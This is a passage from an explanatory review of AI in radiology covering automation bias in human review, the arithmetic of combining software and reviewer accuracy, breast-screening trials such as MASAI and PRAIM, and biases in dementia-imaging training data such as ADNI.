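Time pressure has had less study. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of their images. The experts did not make more automation errors under the limit, but their errors were larger. A common measure of such influence is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

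If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Moving halfway is sensible when the advice is sound and independent, so a weight of 0.5 is not itself a sign of bias. The danger is giving bad advice the same weight as good advice. In a related analysis, experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and its weight increased when time was short.

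### When the software is rarely wrong

The AI makes mistakes far more often in the experiments than a radiologist would see at work. If 6 in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer and the software finds 85% of the cancers, it misses about one per 1,100 mammograms. Taib's readers saw 14 mistakes in 60 cases. Seeing that many might make readers more careful, so radiologists in hospitals could catch a smaller share of mistakes than readers did in the experiments. However, more accurate software also makes fewer mistakes for readers to miss.

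None of these experiments varied only how often the AI was wrong, so the effect of its error rate is uncertain. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by showing how much readers respond to the frequency of cancer. The radiologists who originally screened the women, when cancer was rare, detected 61% of the cancers. The radiologists in the study detected 81% without AI when half the women had cancer, but they also raised many more false alarms. If people search harder when they expect to find something, they may search less hard for the AI's mistakes when they expect none.

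### Changing the order

One proposed remedy is to hide the AI findings until the radiologist has recorded an answer. Pesapane recommends this to trainees as the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring, but his experiment gives it little support. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. Readers who saw the AI's suggestion first followed it when it was wrong in 65 of 180 cases, while those who saw it afterwards changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180.

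The difference of four cases could easily be due to chance. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because a reader who saw the AI first might have given the same wrong answer without it. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite older studies of computer-aided detection, a forerunner of current AI, in which poor software did more harm when readers saw its marks from the start than when they saw them after a first reading.

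### Heat maps and explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's answer. In Pesapane's experiment, adding one roughly halved how often readers followed the AI's wrong suggestions, from 36.1% to 17.8% among readers who saw the AI's answer first and from 33.9% to 17.2% among those who saw it second.

However, the session with heat maps always came last, after the six readers had seen the same mammograms twice. The way the researchers created the errors may also have made them easier to catch. If they changed the suggested category but not the heat map, the two would sometimes have disagreed and revealed the error. When software makes a mistake of its own, the heat map shows the area that led to the mistake and may make it more convincing, as Pesapane warns.

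Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found much less benefit in a larger group. They had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms, with wrong suggestions for 8 of the 30 breasts. Some radiologists could also open a heat map, either alone or with a list of features such as a lump's density and shape. The radiologists tended to follow wrong suggestions with or without these explanations. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, so they may not resemble what real software would produce. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on heat maps to expose mistakes. They are least likely to help with a tumour the software overlooked, since the software may have given that area little weight.

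### Warnings, labels and thresholds

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also tested warnings. Before reading the images, some radiologists watched a video about the weaknesses of medical AI, while others watched one about its strengths, one about both, or no video. Wrong suggestions still influenced the radiologists who had been warned. Training may not prevent this either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, cites a trial outside radiology in which wrong AI advice misled doctors who had received training in AI.

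Dratsch suggested other remedies to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America: showing the probability the software assigns to each answer, teaching users how it reaches its answers, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test these. The radiologists in the Swedish study could see a suspicion score for every mammogram and still missed 39 cancers, so showing a score does not guarantee that readers will avoid mistakes. A low score may even encourage a reader to dismiss a real tumour.

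Telling reviewers that they are checking a machine may help a little. Sossavi and colleagues randomly revealed or concealed whether the first reader was AI or human. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. These percentages appear to be of all cases, not just those with an error. Telling reviewers is easy, and most radiologists who use AI already know that they are using it.

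Manufacturers can also lower the software's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. Taib's group favours this because readers can dismiss false marks but tend to overlook what the software does not mark. The extra marks slow reading, since the group's readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. The approach also depends on readers dismissing the false marks, and Sossavi's second readers left about half the false alarms in place.

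### Loss of skill

All these remedies require a reviewer who can still read the image without help. The main evidence that this ability may decline comes from outside radiology, in a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Sánchez reports that, when working without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

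A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI over the same period would have helped to separate these explanations. Sánchez calls the finding a signal that needs further testing and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any loss of skill might be.

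The study also does not show that patients did worse when the AI was switched on. Sánchez also cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor could find more adenomas with AI and become less able to find them without it. This would be a problem when the software was unavailable or failed to mark a tumour. Sánchez recommends measuring how clinicians perform with and without AI. A radiology department could do so by occasionally switching the software off for a set of scans with known answers.

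## Is AI with human review more accurate than either alone?

Whether a reviewer improves the software's results depends on how many of its mistakes the reviewer catches and how often the reviewer overrules it when it is right. Good software is right far more often than it is wrong, so the harm from rejecting a small share of its correct findings can outweigh the benefit of catching a large share of its mistakes. A reviewer who misses most of the mistakes can still improve the results if they rarely overrule correct findings.

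### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software with 90% sensitivity reads the scans of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. It finds 90 of the people who are ill and misses 10. A radiologist then reviews every scan. She dismisses 5% of the true findings, losing 4.5 cases on average, and catches 30% of the misses, gaining 3. Sensitivity after her review is 88.5%, compared with 90% for the software alone.

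If s is the software's sensitivity, d is the share of its true findings that the reviewer dismisses, and c is the share of its misses that the reviewer catches, then:

Sensitivity after review = s(1 − d) + (1 − s)c

Suppose a radiologist catches a fraction c of the findings the software misses and dismisses a fraction d of the true findings it flags. If the software's sensitivity is s, her review raises sensitivity only if c is more than s ÷ (1 − s) times as large as d. More sensitive software is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on. If she dismisses 5% of the true findings, she must catch more than 20% of the misses when the software has 80% sensitivity, more than 45% when it has 90%, and more than 95% when it has 95%.

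The software also raises false alarms in 90 of the 900 healthy people and clears the other 810. If the radiologist rejects half of the false alarms, she removes 45. If she wrongly sees disease in 2% of the healthy people the software cleared, she adds about 16. The formula has the same form, with p for the software's specificity, a for the share of cleared healthy people in whom the reviewer raises a new false alarm, and r for the share of false alarms the reviewer rejects:

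Specificity after review = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.932

| | Software alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | 11.5 |
| False alarms | 90 | 61.2 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 90% | 93.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 59% |

Review has reduced false alarms but increased missed cases, preventing about 19 false alarms for each additional missed case. That might be worthwhile if a positive result leads to surgery, but not if a missed case is fatal. The manufacturer could get a similar result without using any of the radiologist's time by raising the software's threshold for a positive finding. To find out whether the radiologist adds anything, researchers would have to compare her results with the software's at several thresholds.

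Review can also improve both sensitivity and specificity. In the double-reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the second readers raised sensitivity from 86% to 88% and specificity from 72% to 82%. But radiologists had done about half of the first readings, so these figures combine review of AI with review of radiologists.

### Advice that did not help on average

A radiologist and a program should be more accurate together than either is alone if each has information the other lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, a 2019 research program called CheXpert, used only the image. An answer counted as correct if it matched the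 combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

The main analysis covered two broad kinds of abnormality. CheXpert's area under the curve was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its scores and the radiologists' own answers reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

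The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when its score was in the middle of the range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people revise a probability. It works with odds, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4:

Log odds with AI = b × log strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds without AI

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its score is in a patient with the abnormality than in one without it. In this formula, b is the weight the radiologist gives to that evidence, and d is the weight they give to their own opinion. Both weights should be 1 if the radiologist counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologists' own opinion.

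The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's score as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who did only that would adjust their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%. The AI usually scores shadows like this at 60%, but it scores this one at 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, she takes the score as evidence of the abnormality and raises her estimate. But the score is low for such a shadow, so she should have lowered her estimate.

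The researchers sorted the radiologists' unaided answers by what the AI's score would suggest to somebody who made this mistake:

| AI's score, treated as independent evidence | Share of answers | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed the right way, but looked no stronger than it was | 25.1% | −9.5 percentage points |
| Pointed the right way, but looked stronger than it was | 52.4% | +3.2 percentage points |
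| Pointed the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 percentage points |

Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct answer. Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost cancel out.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the AI's advice should decide each case. They considered one abnormality, airspace opacity (a white area in the lung), and assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost of a miss rose, the share of cases that should involve a radiologist rose to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's advice. The most accurate division of cases led to less costly errors than radiologists made alone and saved about $4.90 per case.

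This division of cases has only been calculated, not tried in practice. Radiologists might read differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases. The calculation also treats one abnormality at a time and assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI, so better training could change the answer.

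### Which radiologists gain

Some radiologists may benefit from AI even though the average participant in Agarwal and colleagues' study, first circulated in 2023, did not. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysing 140 of the participants across 15 findings. With AI, the average error fell by 1.4 percentage points for the radiologist who improved most and rose by 1.3 for the one who worsened most. When radiologists judged only whether the X-ray was abnormal, the change ranged from a 5.6-point fall in error to an 8.9-point rise.

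Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Many people expect weaker readers to benefit most, but accuracy without AI no longer reliably predicted improvement when Yu and colleagues used separate X-rays to measure the two. If a study uses the same X-rays for both, chance can make AI seem to help weaker readers more. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays without AI will probably do better on them the next time, with or without help. Inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

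In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked again at all 227 radiologists. Their accuracy across the 15 findings was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, or about five more correct answers per 1,000. Martin also measured calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated by this measure. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than others with equal calibration, or better calibrated than others with equal accuracy.

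The links are modest, and neither was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists that Martin built to approximate Yu's sample. It makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong would use advice better, but a hospital could not use these links with much confidence to decide who should have AI.

Other X-ray studies have been more favourable to AI-assisted reading. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that AI raised readers' sensitivity by 3.6 to 13 percentage points and greatly increased the area under the curve for readers who were not radiologists. It rates the evidence that AI helps people read X-rays as moderate, and the evidence on AI reading them alone as low.

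Hospital records show how often radiologists overrule AI in practice, but not how often they are right to do so. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positives at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have started checking it less carefully. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the rejected positives were real clots and how many of the accepted ones were not. Patient mortality did not change, but it is not sensitive enough to reveal a modest number of missed clots.

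### Breast screening with AI triage

Breast screening provides better evidence because researchers can follow the women and count the cancers that screening missed. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a mammogram that did not lead to a diagnosis, either between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two arrangements. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, according to Lund University, AI used its risk scores to send each mammogram to either one or two radiologists. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

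| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was mainly meant to check that AI did not make screening worse. The researchers decided in advance that the interval-cancer rate could be at most 20% higher with AI than without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval was within that limit, but the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not powered to show superiority.

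There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI than without (75 against 89), and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive.

The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of AI. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while interval cancers fell from about 93 to 82. So AI helped radiologists find roughly 80 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 from appearing between screenings. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Trials calculate sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding harmless cancers also raises it.

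The reduction in work is clearer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports an earlier finding that radiologists using AI did 44% less screen reading. They still performed at least as well as two radiologists reading every mammogram.

### Breast screening with a second look

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which tested a different arrangement among 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, and in the AI group at least one of them used software from the German company Vara.

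The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these suspicious mammograms without any marks. If the radiologist called one normal, the software displayed a warning and highlighted a suspicious area, and the radiologist decided whether to change the answer.

Radiologists saw an AI warning on 2,233 mammograms and changed their answer on 1,077. As a result, 541 women were called back, of whom 204 had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were also right.

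After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Radiologists called back 37.4 women per 1,000 when using AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

PRAIM was observational, so these figures are less certain than MASAI's. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for mammograms already tagged as normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the difference comes from adjusting for this. The adjustment was reasonable and several checks supported it, but a randomised trial would not have needed it.

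Most of the additional cancers were also at an early stage. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the early cancers would have become dangerous, while others would never have needed treatment. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to clarify the proportion of each.

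### What about AI alone?

MASAI and PRAIM compared radiologists working with AI to radiologists working without it. In both studies, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so neither tested AI alone. The results support adding AI to human reading in the two ways studied, but they cannot show that the combination is more accurate than AI alone.

In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged the mammograms of 154,891 women as normal. Radiologists still called back 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 women called back. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and callbacks 15.0% lower. On these figures, human review of the normal mammograms found few additional cancers and caused many false alarms.

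However, the 20 cancers may understate what a careful reader could find. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, nearly twice the rate with the AI viewer. The tag may have reassured the radiologists who used the viewer, or they may have chosen different mammograms to read with it. Both counts are small, and neither includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

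*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's AI software with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service. The software detected 54.1% of the cancers and the radiologist 43.7%. Both figures are low, probably because the study counted cancers over 39 months of follow-up, including some that nobody could have seen on the mammogram. Specificity was 94.3% for the software and 95.2% for the radiologist. Britain's screening service uses two readers, so this comparison doesn't show whether the software is more accurate than the service.

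The most direct evidence on combining AI with human review is a retrospective analysis by Leibig and colleagues, which Eisemann and colleagues cite as the basis for PRAIM's design. In it, the AI classified the mammograms for which its confidence was high, and radiologists read the rest. This combination did better than either alone, but the analysis was a simulation, and Vara later tested the approach only with radiologists reading every mammogram.

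### Dividing the work

Leibig's approach sends a radiologist the cases on which the software has low confidence. But a radiologist may do no better on those cases if the image is hard for everyone. A more refined approach, learned deferral, estimates whether the software or the radiologist is more likely to be right. Suppose the software is right on 70% of images of one kind and radiologists on 65%, while on another kind the software is right on 92% and radiologists on 97%. The software should handle the first kind and radiologists the second. A rule based only on the software's confidence could do the reverse, because the software is right less often on the first kind.

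To train such a program, developers need images with known answers and a record of what radiologists said about them without AI. The program learns to diagnose and to choose which images to hand over. During training, it incurs a penalty for its own mistakes on the images it keeps and for the radiologists' mistakes on the others:

Total error = share of images the software keeps and gets wrong + share it hands over and the radiologist gets wrong

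Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a method of this kind in 2020. Because radiologists differ, as Yu's study found, a program trained on one group's mistakes may hand the wrong cases to another group. Radiologists' mistakes may also change once they see only the cases the program hands over.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a limit on fixed rules for combining AI and human predictions. If a hospital has only a probability from the AI and one from the radiologist for each scan, and each party's probabilities are accurate on average, any fixed rule for combining them can do worse than both parties in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Using confidence to choose between them doesn't solve this, because a very confident prediction can still be the less accurate one. A hospital therefore needs evidence about where each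 party makes mistakes. The theorem doesn't show that combinations usually fail, but the paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which most studies found that people working with AI did not outperform the better of the two alone.

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard University, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, draw a practical conclusion: AI and radiologists should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three models:

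- AI first: the software prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image.
- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the image, and the software drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the software handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

Under the first two models, a radiologist still interprets every image, so roles can be separated without removing human review. Case allocation removes that review for some patients, such as those whose scans the software clears as normal.

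Rajpurkar told RSNA that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." That fits the chest X-ray experiment, which he co-authored, but the final MASAI results, published six months after his proposal, make the case less clear. In MASAI, AI both allocated the work and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to consider, and screening did at least as well as before. The trial doesn't show whether the allocation would have worked as well without the marks. A trial that kept the allocation and randomly switched the marks on or off would answer this. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes before hospitals adopt any of the models widely.

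### Dementia imaging

The studies of icobrain aria, StateViewer and Prima are not comparable with MASAI because none of them randomly assigned patients to have their scans read with or without AI and then tracked their outcomes.

The icobrain aria figures do show the trade-off described at the start of this section. Radiologists using the software found more bleeds than they did alone. They found fewer than the software did by itself, but they also raised fewer false alarms than it did. Sensitivity fell from the software's apparent 87% to 79%, so the radiologists must have dismissed at least 9% of the bleeds it had found. If they also caught 30% of the bleeds it missed, they dismissed about 14%.

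A trial of AI for diagnosing dementia would take longer than one for breast screening. A biopsy can confirm breast cancer within weeks, but a doctor may need years of follow-up to learn whether Alzheimer's disease caused a patient's mild memory loss. Even a positive amyloid test does not prove that it did. AI for monitoring treatment would be easier to study. Researchers could randomly assign patients starting lecanemab or donanemab to have their MRI scans read with or without the software, then count how often brain swelling or bleeding got worse because a doctor had not paused the drug in time. They would also need to count patients who stopped a useful treatment because of a false alarm.

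## What goes wrong when the training data are biased or limited?

Without randomised trials in dementia, hospitals have to judge the software by how well it classified scans that researchers collected. The people in those scans may differ from a hospital's own patients in age, ethnicity, education or general health, and the scans may come from different machines. The software can then be wrong far more often for some patients than for others, even if its overall accuracy looks good.

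### How an average hides a group

Suppose developers test a program on 200 people with a disease, 180 from a larger group and 20 from a smaller one. The program finds 162 of the 180 (90%) but only 12 of the 20 (60%). Its overall sensitivity is 174 out of 200, or 87%, close to the larger group's 90%. The smaller group makes up a tenth of the patients but nearly a third of the missed cases (8 out of 26).

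Reporting the groups separately would reveal the problem but not how large it is. If the program found 12 of only 20 patients in the smaller group, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 36% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval). If it found three of five, the range would be 15% to 95%, too wide to tell whether the groups differed. If it found 120 of 200, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

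### Groups missing from the training data

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error across all the images. A patient group that supplies 2% of the images usually has little effect on that total, so the model can stay poor at reading that group's images and still do well overall.

Software trained mainly on adults may not work safely in children, according to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. It cites research in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices. In 2022, the American College of Radiology warned of a triage tool that had failed to detect bleeding in a child's brain.

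The British guidance includes an invented case of this kind. An emergency department uses adult-only software to move abnormal head CTs up the reading list. A child with a brain bleed waits several hours because the software does not flag the scan. The radiographer noticed the bleed but assumed the software would flag it. Afterwards, the hospital keeps the software for adults and puts every child's head CT at the top of the list.

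### Labels that repeat clinicians' mistakes

A model learns to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones. Many dementia programs learn from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that has collected scans since the mid-2000s and shares them with researchers. ADNI first classified its participants by symptoms and memory tests. Amyloid PET, added later, showed no amyloid in about 25% of the group with mild dementia and 45% of the group with mild cognitive impairment, according to *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* (Aisen, Donohue and colleagues, 2024).

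Suppose a program trained on such labels matches them perfectly. It reports Alzheimer's disease in all 100 people with that label and scores 100% sensitivity, although 25 of them lack the amyloid that defines the disease. Testing it on more scans labeled the same way would not reveal the error.

Label errors do more harm to a group when they are concentrated in it. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and measured how often the models classified patients with an abnormality as healthy. In the Boston collection, the models made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. They also made it more often for Hispanic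 women than for white women.

The same groups had fewer false alarms, as if the models required a higher score to classify these patients as ill, rather than simply being less accurate for them. The labels came from clinical records, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors also under-diagnose some of these groups, including Black patients with chronic lung disease. If the doctors' errors are in the labels, the true gap could be larger than the measured one, because classifying an ill patient as healthy would count as correct when the doctor had made the same mistake.

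The pattern was different in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, a research hospital that selects its patients. There, the models under-diagnosed men and people over 80 most often, though the figure for the over-80s was based on only 37 X-rays. Which groups fare worse also depends on the measure. A smaller share of "healthy" results were wrong among women and younger patients than among men and older patients, because women and younger patients were less likely to be ill.

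### Shortcuts

A model may also learn a feature that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose developers collect 500 scans from a memory clinic, where 400 of the patients have Alzheimer's, and 500 from a general hospital, where 50 do. The two scanners produce slightly different images. A model that recognised only the scanner, and labelled only the memory clinic's scans "Alzheimer's", would be right on 850 of the 1,000 scans. It would do about as well on new scans from the same two places. At another hospital with the memory clinic's type of scanner, it would label every scan "Alzheimer's".

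Models can also use age, sex and race as shortcuts. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models could identify patients' self-reported race from several kinds of image, including chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. According to the review *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, age and tissue density did not explain the result. The models could identify race even from images too degraded for experts to recognise as medical images.

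A later study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, had less clear-cut results. Its models predicted age and sex well, but they predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well to another institution. The researchers think the models picked up other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. How well a model recognises race therefore seems to depend on the type of image and on which patients are in the dataset.

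A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use sex and race when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. They first confirmed that models could identify both from brain MRI. They then built unbalanced training sets from ADNI scans, for example with one sex over-represented among people with Alzheimer's and the other among healthy people, and reversed the pattern in the test set.

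Performance fell substantially when sex was the misleading clue, and it fell more for recognising Alzheimer's than for recognising healthy people. It fell less when race was the clue, but ADNI had too few Black participants for the researchers to create an equally strong imbalance. The experiment shows that a model can use sex as a shortcut for recognising Alzheimer's, but not how often this happens with ordinary training data, where the imbalance is usually milder.

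### Changes in scanners and software

Distribution shift is a difference between the images or patients used in training and those the software is used on. It can occur even when the patients stay the same. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where the AI's recall rate tripled after a routine upgrade to the mammography system, and the AI flagged nearly half of all mammograms. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, so the old threshold for flagging them no longer suited the AI's scores. A new threshold brought the recall rate back to an acceptable level.

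An update to the AI itself can have a similar effect. After a hospital updated its software for measuring lung nodules, an audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions detected different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change follow-up.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews tests of AI models outside the places where they were developed. Specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points in these tests, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of them. A hospital that checked only whether the software still found disease could miss a large rise in false alarms.

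### The wrong comparison group

Volumetry has another weakness because it compares each patient with a reference population. The 72-year-old woman's hippocampi measured 5.6 millilitres, which put her at the 4th percentile of a population that averaged 7.0. If healthy women from her own background averaged 6.6 millilitres, with the same standard deviation of 0.8, she would be at about the 11th percentile among them. A flag set at the 5th percentile of the original population would then mark about 13% of those healthy women.

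A reference population can also be too healthy. If researchers exclude people with diabetes or high blood pressure, an older patient with ordinary health problems may look abnormal by comparison. Hidden disease in the reference population has the opposite effect. Aisen and colleagues report that more than a third of ADNI's participants with normal cognition had amyloid. If these participants' hippocampi had already begun to shrink, including them would lower the average hippocampal volume and make a patient's early shrinkage look normal.

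The outlines may also depend on research volunteers. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, note that segmentation software relies partly on brain atlases from study databases. A hospital therefore needs to know who was in both the atlas and the reference population.

### Who is in ADNI?

ADNI was set up to help design drug trials, and its participants resemble the people who join such trials. By 2024 it had enrolled 2,482 people, about half of them women:

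| | First phase (ADNI1) | Third phase (ADNI3, from 2016) | All phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93.0% | 78.3% | 87.9% |
| Black | 4.8% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Hispanic or Latino, of any race | 2.3% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Average education | 15.5 years | 16.4 years | 16.1 years |

Recruitment has become more diverse, and ADNI4, the current phase, aims to go further. But ADNI still has only 192 Black and 65 Asian participants in total. If 17% of each group had dementia, as in ADNI overall, that would be about 33 Black and 11 Asian people. Developers who kept a fifth of these patients for testing would have six or seven Black patients and two Asian patients, too few to measure sensitivity in either group.

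Sixteen years of education is roughly a university degree. Only 15% of participants had 12 years or fewer, according to *Tackling a Major Deficiency of Diversity in Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutic Trials*. This imbalance could affect a program that analyses only the scan, because people with more education can probably lose more brain tissue before symptoms become obvious. ADNI adjusted its memory-test cut-offs for education, but volumetry usually adjusts only for age, sex and head size.

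The first phase of ADNI also required participants to be in good general health. Patients in a memory clinic often have other illnesses, including other brain diseases. The training data for a model built on ADNI probably include few scans that show Alzheimer's, several strokes and the effects of long-standing diabetes together.

Other US research has similar gaps. In *Temporalis muscle biomarkers from routine brain MRI and risk of dementia*, 7.5% of participants in the sample from the ADNI cohort were Black, compared with 24.2% in the sample from the ARIC cohort. The review *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA* found that participants in the typical imaging study were 88.9% white. Of the 1,745 studies that took their participants from an existing cohort without reporting race or ethnicity, 94% used the same ten cohorts.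 Several papers that report high accuracy may therefore have tested their programs on many of the same people.

### ADNI-trained models in other populations

Few researchers test their models on independent data. *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites three reviews of MRI-based models for Alzheimer's disease, in which 2 of 81, none of 16 and 6 of 114 studies included such a test.

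In one of the better tests, researchers trained a classifier on 6,856 ADNI scans after preparing it with images from more than 200 sites and scanners. Its area under the curve was above 0.96 in ADNI and in three other mostly Western collections, but 0.913 when they applied it, without retraining, to a study of 722 people at a Beijing hospital. This means that if the classifier compared a random healthy person with a random person with Alzheimer's, it would score the healthy person higher about 9 times in 100 in Beijing and fewer than 4 times in 100 in the other collections.

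That is still good performance, and the model clearly did not depend on features found only in Western patients. Lu and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 95.2%, but they got it by lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.38 after seeing the Beijing results. A hospital using the original threshold would have found fewer cases. To estimate the sensitivity fairly, the researchers would need to test the new threshold on other Chinese patients.

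The fall might not be due to ethnicity. All the Beijing scans came from one machine, and the participants, whose average age was 66, were younger than ADNI's. But the patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's had to have more advanced dementia than ADNI required, which should have made them easier to recognise.

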